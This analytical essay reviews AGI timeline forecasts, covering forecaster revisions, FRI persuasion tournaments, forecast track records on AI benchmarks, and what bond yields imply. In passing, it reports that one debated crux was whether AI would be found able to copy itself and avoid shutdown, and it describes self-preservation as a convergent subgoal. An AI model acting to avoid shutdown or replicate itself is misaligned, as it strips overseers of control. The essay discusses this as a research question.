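The forecasters may instead share a mood. FutureSearch describes forecasts shifting with which companies were prominent: earlier after ChatGPT, later when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini had the lead role, and earlier again with Anthropic's rapid progress. The author writes that "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update," but admits to having a fair idea of which way the next update will go. Forecasters also consult each other. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all appear in the tracker, and Kokotajlo set one of his August inputs partly by deferring to the other two.

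The two explanations imply different shifts among forecasters who start far apart. Suppose AI improves for a year in line with its past trend. Someone who had put a 50% chance on a breakthrough that would bring AGI within two years should move their date later, while someone who thought the trend was about to end should move theirs earlier. Such news brings dates closer together, whereas a change of mood would move everyone's date in the same direction, whatever they had expected.

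By that standard, the 2025 revisions are ambiguous, since nearly everyone who revised moved to a later date. The early 2026 revisions were just as uniform, but news is the better explanation for them, because even forecasters with very early dates said that progress had surprised them, and METR's measurements supported them. The tracker can't settle the question, because its author chose the forecasters, judged whose definitions were close enough, and grouped the forecasts into four periods.

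The November revisions came mostly from a single METR report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a strong update toward shorter timelines if the report is taken at face value, and Mowshowitz lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among others who revised their dates after it. Readers can't fully check the report. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the investigation, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the public version omits most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, including their reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the faster pace. Treating each of these revisions as a separate confirmation would count METR's judgment several times.

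### What a run of earlier dates implies

Over a longer period, most of the well-known forecasts have shifted to much earlier dates. Metaculus' median for general AI is about 40 years earlier than it was in 2020, and Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. One big surprise could explain shifts like these, but a forecaster who keeps moving in the same direction more likely started with a date that was too late or gave each new piece of evidence too little weight.

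In 2020, many members' forecasts gave late dates, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a prior in favor of early dates explains the community's forecasts. A shared prior could still have affected how strongly people reacted to ChatGPT and later models. This history also doesn't apply to every member. Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 in 2022, and his current dates are close to that, so we can't learn much from his later revisions about how he first arrived at 2027.

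A group's median can also move without anyone changing their mind. The AGI question on Metaculus has attracted many new forecasters over the years. If most of them expected AGI soon, perhaps because excitement about AI drew them to it, their arrival would have moved the median earlier. Following the same individuals, as FutureSearch does, avoids this problem.

### How outsiders moved

The Forecasting Research Institute tracked individuals outside the community by asking LEAP's panel the same question in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. It asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, using Nate Silver's ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

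| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two rows cover 264 people who answered both times. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended close to where the experts had begun. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

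These modest changes don't show that the panelists ignored the evidence, because someone who had correctly anticipated the year's progress had no reason to move. Among individuals, 15% went up by more than one point, 11% went down by more than one point, and the rest stayed within a point of their first answer. In FutureSearch's tracker, by contrast, everyone who revised their forecast in early 2026 moved in the same direction. LEAP's members may rely on more varied sources, or they may have forgotten their first answers and given slightly different numbers by chance.

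The question was about AI's impact, so a panelist could have moved their AGI date earlier without changing their answer. It was also the first question the institute had repeated, so there is no comparable figure for changes in the panel's AGI dates.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when the groups argue with each other, which LEAP's surveys don't show. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about threats to humanity. Accounts differ on whether 80 or 89 of them were superforecasters, but 89 is probably right, because that many superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

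*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of discussion and forecasts. At the end, participants saw what the other groups had said and could revise once more. The organizers paid for accuracy and offered prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, so on long-run questions the organizers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

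*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the results on three versions of the question about advanced AI.

| Median answer | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year that "advanced AI" arrives | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |

The criteria for "advanced AI" combined parts of Metaculus' two AGI questions but left out the model-car requirement. The last row comes from a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor completely, or an equally profound economic transformation. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would say by 2050 that AGI existed, but only a 13% chance that it would exist by 2070. Different definitions, and partly different respondents, may explain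 some of this inconsistency.

The spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% during the tournament. The spread among the AI experts widened by 35%, though only nine of them answered.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, at least on the risks that were the tournament's main subject. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues as Bayesians would, but less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they point out that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other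 participants were.

Participants also had more ordinary explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that anyone settles complex disagreements in comment threads and had wanted to arrange calls. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people meant to persuade others had left. The sample was also skewed, as 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

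Superforecasters seem to have responded more to events since the tournament than to argument during it. After the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and a median of 2047 if it did, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. The odds have therefore risen more than fourfold, for a date 23 years sooner. The comparison is rough, because the two panels may have had different members and LEAP's definition excludes physical work, but the change is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

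### Eight weeks of closer argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more contact between them. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, FRI, 2024) describes a project with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, debated online and talked by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

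Their task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their beliefs about an existential catastrophe. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
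| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Some of the small convergence in the first two rows was due to outside events rather than argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

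The skeptics and the concerned group both considered powerful AI very likely this century. The project defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thought. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045, while the skeptics expected this to happen four centuries later. The project didn't ask either group for a median date for powerful AI, so they could still have disagreed by decades about when it would arrive.

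Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides had not misunderstood each other or failed to try hard enough, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the gap between them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weaker cruxes.

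Their disagreement seemed to come from different views of how the world works. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were any use for forecasting.

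Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. This may be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information. In either case, a few respected people could change a whole group's view, which makes it harder to tell whether the group is responding to new information or to a shared mood.

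### Where the burden of proof falls

Evidence that both sides interpret the same way can't change the ratio between their odds, so the disagreement that remains after argument is informative. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the skeptics' at the start of the collaboration (1 to 3, compared with 1 to 999) and about 208 times the skeptics' at the end. On a logarithmic scale, the gap narrowed by about 8% over the eight weeks. The remaining gap must come from different starting odds, different interpretations of the evidence, or evidence that one side still lacked.

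The first two explanations are both forms of differing priors. Missing evidence is a more plausible explanation for gaps between surveys, because many outsiders have never encountered the community's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that only 21% of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Missing evidence is a weaker explanation for the disagreement in the collaboration, where the skeptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain their opponents' case. The skeptics may still have lacked understanding that comes only from years of work on AI.

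The collaboration was about catastrophe, so it is indirect evidence about AGI dates. The disagreement over dates is also much smaller. A safety leader and LEAP's median expert give odds of AGI by 2039 that differ by a factor of at least four, compared with 208 for catastrophe. Evidence that barely changed the disagreement over catastrophe could therefore still resolve the one over dates.

To the extent that priors explain the gap in dates, neither side can settle the disagreement by pointing to evidence both have already seen. Each needs a separate reason to trust its prior. The skeptics have an obvious one, since most things change slowly and most predictions of upheaval have been wrong. People who expect AGI by 2033 therefore have to show why AI is an exception.

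However, the assumption of slow change also implies forecasts about AI, and if those keep failing, people who rely on the assumption need to explain why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Much of the burden of proof about AI's abilities has therefore shifted to people who expect current trends to stall. But forecasts of slow change have not failed comparably on how quickly capable AI would transform the economy or displace human decision-makers, so the burden of proof there remains with people who expect these changes to happen fast.

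## Which groups have forecast AI progress best so far

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2033 or 2050 yet, but the dates for many shorter-term forecasts about AI have passed. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to four results in AI.

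| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

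### What one Olympiad medal is worth

AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold level at the Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the other group 2.3%, so the likelihood ratio in the experts' favor is about 3.7. A reader who had thought the two groups' views of AI progress equally likely to be right should now give the experts' view about a 79% chance of being right.

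If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have favored the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.07 (97.7/91.4). A forecaster who gives an unlikely event a higher chance than everyone else does gains much more if it happens than they lose if it doesn't. A fair record therefore has to include the unlikely events that didn't happen.

In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known people in AI safety, publicly disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they staked only credibility. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit (a likelihood ratio of 2), and failure would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky won, and Christiano confirmed the result.

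Christiano's 8% was close to the tournament experts' 8.6%, so the community as a whole did not clearly outperform them. Yudkowsky's 16% was seven times the superforecasters' figure, and he gave it months before they gave theirs. Traders on Manifold did better than either man. One commenter reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%, which he thought was a bargain, though another said the market behaved oddly at first. Members of the community also bet against each other later. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes one such bet, with Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI.

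Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. But he also described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate.

The medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both systems solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold. A US team coach's difficulty scale rates those five problems at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy, and earlier AI systems could already solve problems of similar difficulty. With a harder set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and the superforecasters' prediction would have looked accurate.

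Metaculus asked stricter questions, which the experimental Google and OpenAI systems couldn't settle. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a median of July 2026 for gold by an open-source AI, with the middle half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. By March 2025, the 21 people answering Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) had a median of December 2025. These forecasts don't show that Metaculus users had more foresight than the experts, even though the dates compare well with the July 2025 result. They were made two years or more after the tournament, when a Google system had already solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad.

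Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023 that provide a fairer test of Metaculus. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. But *AI forecasting two years in* reports that in the second year, the Hypermind forecasters did better than Metaculus on MATH but were far off on MMLU, despite having an extra month of information.

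### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes

Todd reviewed more recent forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. He belongs to the community and co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he has an interest in showing that skeptics were wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's own publications confirm the panel's numbers in the first three rows below.

| Question | LEAP median | Outcome |
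|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

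The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, so he was also years too late.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming test soon after the survey closed in December 2025, which already matched the experts' forecast for 2030. The panel's forecast was much too low, but the result is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems when the panel answered and each was worth almost seven percentage points. A reader replied that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, so GPT-5.2's five added only two.

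Todd says that AI reached the panel's time horizon forecast in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's account differs slightly. It says METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. That was above the public's median forecast of 3 hours but slightly below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

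The same survey asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight would take 2.4 doublings. If "2030" means the middle of that year, the experts were forecasting a doubling about every 21 months, and the superforecasters one about every 11. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and its recent estimates have been about half that. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, which suggests that some of them had learned from their earlier misses.

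Another miss was partly due to a faulty baseline. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%. But LEAP had told its panelists that the figure for late 2024 was 2%, so those who answered 4% thought they were predicting that AI use would double. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised it to a midpoint of 4.1%.

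Hardly anyone foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were furthest off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem. According to Todd, an OpenAI system seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. An early solution is consistent with that forecast, though a quarter of the experts had put the chance below 30%.

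People closer to the community did no better. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had answered. The question also requires a peer-reviewed publication, which adds some delay, but not nine years.

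### How people with short timelines did

For its 2025 survey, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These views are common in the AI safety community, so the survey is a reasonable test of that community's judgment over one year.

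Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasters' median predictions with the results. The AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, both of which have a stake in the outcome, helped write it.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
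| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between the AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's experts. Scores had just jumped from 2% to 24% when many of the AI Digest's respondents answered, and they correctly expected about 40% a year later. LEAP's experts answered in the second half of 2025 and expected 75% by 2030, a level AI had passed by September 2026. LEAP's experts were forecasting more than four years ahead rather than one, but the AI Digest's respondents seem to have judged the pace better.

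Their revenue forecasts were much worse. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many reasoned that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected public concern to grow faster than it did, and some thought job losses would drive it.

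*AI 2027* is the community's most detailed public forecast. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote it, estimated in August 2026 that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after its publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, projecting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

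However, the authors were grading their own work, and the scenario described the path they thought most likely, while their median dates were later. They could also score only the least controversial part. The scenario's boldest prediction is that AI will automate AI research and progress will then accelerate sharply, mostly from 2027 onward. Tracking events well for 16 months doesn't show that the forecast is right about what comes next.

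### Dates that came too early

The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only the Olympiad gold had come true. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce. The fifth prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

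Five predictions are too few to rank anyone, and these were included in the ledger because they were high-profile. Its verdicts were also checked using two language models. The test for Hinton's prediction was whether demand for radiologists fell, not whether AI could read scans better than they could. Todd judges the company leaders more favorably and suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that anything promised in six months would take six to 18. That allowance is generous, since it would stretch a forecast of AGI in three years to as many as nine.

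In early 2023, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was January 2026, but the question was still open in October 2026. This is a mild miss, because an event should come later than a forecaster's median about half the time, and the question may have stayed open partly because nobody ran the required tests. Nobody appears to have scored the community's older predictions systematically. People tend to remember successes like Yudkowsky's, so the community's record probably seems better than it is.

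Most groups correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd, for example, wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. People with short and long timelines largely agreed on this, so the outcome does little to show which of them forecast better, but it counts against anyone who expected early mass unemployment.

The groups may keep agreeing about growth for some time. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected major advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual medium-term forecasts of 2.0%. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI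 would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A good record of forecasting AI's abilities is therefore only weak evidence that a group's forecasts of growth or jobs are right.

### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

The missed forecasts so far provide less information than the same number of independent misses would. Language models improved faster than expected in general, and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to miss on every test. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios from the tournament gives about 65, enough to take a reader from even odds to 98% confidence in the experts' view, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the four results as independent.

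The formula for the effective number of opinions also applies to questions. If the four results have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.6 independent ones, and the combined ratio falls from 65 to about 5. At a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about 3.4, slightly less than for the Olympiad result alone. LEAP's later misses add some evidence, but many of them had the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that many of his own forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which settled questions about mathematics, programming and time horizons at the same time.

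Some of the experts' success on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from technology in their own field. On climate technology, the tournament's experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

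Even a forecaster who predicts benchmark scores perfectly needs a further assumption to predict when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward AGI, so a high score that both expected wouldn't narrow it.

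In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy over one year therefore gave no reason to prefer the earliest dates. The comparison is weak evidence for or against a date of 2050, however, because about four-fifths of the later group still expected such machines by 2040.

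The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament with their estimates of various threats to humanity by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This is a reason not to assume that the best short-term forecasters are also right about the distant future. It applies less directly to AGI dates, since two people can expect AGI in the same year and disagree about its dangers. The accuracy scores also covered every subject in the tournament, so a link between accuracy on AI and beliefs about AI could have gone undetected.

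Simple extrapolation is competitive with all of these groups. Individual participants in the tournament did not beat an algorithm that assumed current trends would continue, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Combining participants' forecasts improved their accuracy considerably, but they still didn't beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. If the community did better on AI mainly because its members trusted the trend, its record supports extrapolating that trend for another year or two, but gives much less support to the claim that progress will accelerate beyond it.

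The record justifies giving the community's forecasts somewhat more weight than before. The tournament's likelihood ratio of between 3 and 5 favors experts over superforecasters, but those experts only partly overlapped with the community. A factor of about three is reasonable for forecasts of AI capabilities in the next year or two. For AGI dates, where accuracy carries over less reliably, the evidence probably supports a factor of two at most.

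The safety leaders' median implies at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2039, while LEAP's experts give about 20%. A reader who took 50% for the leaders and weighted the two groups equally would estimate 35%. Giving the leaders twice the experts' weight would raise that estimate to 40%, and giving them four times the weight would raise it only to 44%.

The record weakens some reasons for expecting AGI late more than it weakens late dates themselves. Anyone who chose 2050 because they thought AI would struggle with difficult mathematics or programming until the 2030s should now choose an earlier date. Someone who chose 2050 because they doubt that such abilities add up to doing whole jobs has much less reason to change their forecast. The tournament's next AI results are due in 2030. One of them, whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, is closer to the question of AGI itself.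 Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favor, and if he hasn't, it will be about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favor.

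## What interest rates and asset prices imply

The prices bond investors accept depend on how rich and how safe they expect to be decades from now, so bond markets could provide an outside check on short AGI timelines. Few of these investors belong to the AI safety community, and they have far more money at stake than anyone betting on AGI directly. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt in early 2023.

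In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. Their argument is about real interest rates, which are rates after inflation:

1. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or, if it went badly wrong, kill everyone.
2. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, because money is worth more to them now, while they are comparatively poor. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either.
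3. When people save less and borrow more, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the savings that remain.
4. So if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years, 30-year real rates would be high.

The formula behind the argument is a version of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

real rate = impatience + risk of death + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Impatience is people's preference for having things sooner, even if they will be no richer later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how strongly they want to shift spending from rich years to poor ones.

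Suppose impatience is 1% a year, aversion is 1 and nobody expects extinction. With ordinary growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. With growth of 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, the real rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate is roughly 13%.

Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%.

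| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% within 20 years | 0.5 points |
| 20% within 20 years | 1.1 points |
| 45% within 20 years | About 3 points |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within 5 years | 13.0 points |

If AGI had these effects, the safety leaders' median forecast of about seven years would imply a rise of 6.5 to 13 points. LEAP's experts give AGI about a one-third chance within 20 years, which would imply a rise of roughly two points.

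### Whether rates follow growth, and where they are now

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) compared 10-year real rates with professional forecasters' 10-year growth expectations. For inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 points higher for each extra percentage point of expected GDP growth. When they compared changes in expectations with changes in rates, a method they consider more reliable, the average effect was about 0.5 points. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth.

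Growth expectations and interest rates are only loosely related. Changes in growth expectations explained 10% or less of the changes in rates, and several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link. The data also contain nothing close to 30% growth. If the average effect held that far outside the data, 30% growth would raise rates by about 15 percentage points, roughly half as much as in the worked example. That would still be an enormous increase, since real rates in the data never exceeded 5%.

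When the post appeared, rates were far below anything the model predicted for short timelines. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real rate of −2.4%. American rates were higher and have risen a good deal since.

| US real rate | End of 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 1.6% | 2.91% (December 2) |
| 30-year | 1.6% | 3.02% (August 20) |

The 10-year figure for 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and the 30-year figure comes from Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). The US Treasury had not auctioned a 30-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of 3% or more since October 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The 30-year real rate is probably still around 3%, because the ordinary 30-year yield, which includes expected inflation, was 5.295% on November 23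 (Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026).

Long-term rates are therefore no longer low, but they are still far below what the model predicts for the safety leaders' dates. If AI explained the whole 1.4-point rise since 2022, the model would imply about a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which is closer to LEAP's forecast than to the safety leaders'.

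But AI expectations probably explain only part of the rise. Phillips (2026, *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*) also points to inflation fears and a strong economic report. Expected inflation alone should not raise real rates, and Chinn (2026, *Is It Real?*) shows that most of the increase in 10-year yields between February and September was in real rates. Inflation can still raise real rates indirectly, for instance if investors expect the central bank to tighten policy.

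Borrowing, some of it for AI, is another cause of higher interest rates. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) mentions heavy corporate borrowing, and Campbell (2026), in *What long-end crowding on the yield curve means for the Fed*, describes technology companies' debt competing with long-dated government bonds for buyers. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also attributes higher rates to that borrowing. Borrowing to build data centers can therefore raise interest rates even if no investor expects AI to make them rich or kill them by 2035.

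Chow and colleagues accept that many things move interest rates, including aging populations and monetary policy, but reply that explosive growth would outweigh them all. This reply is good if investors are confident that explosive growth is coming, but weaker if they see a modest chance of it, because a rise in rates of one or two percentage points is easy to confuse with the effects of inflation and debt.

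### What bonds do when a new model comes out

A narrower test is how bond yields move when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some models.

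Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many kinds of bond. For a 30-day window the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

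They then sorted the releases by how Metaculus' median date for general AI moved at the time. Yields fell by a large and statistically significant amount around the 17 releases when the median moved earlier, and by a small and insignificant amount around the 13 when it moved later. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the median shifted further toward early dates. Bond investors and Metaculus users are mostly different people, so this is some evidence that Metaculus users respond to real news and not only to one another.

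The fall in yields is puzzling because Chow and colleagues predict that good news about AI progress should *raise* them. In the simplest economic model, a fall means investors expect slower growth in consumption or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance. In this model, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 percentage points of growth or 2.9 percentage points of annual probability. A series of impressive AI models seems unlikely to have made investors so much more pessimistic about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

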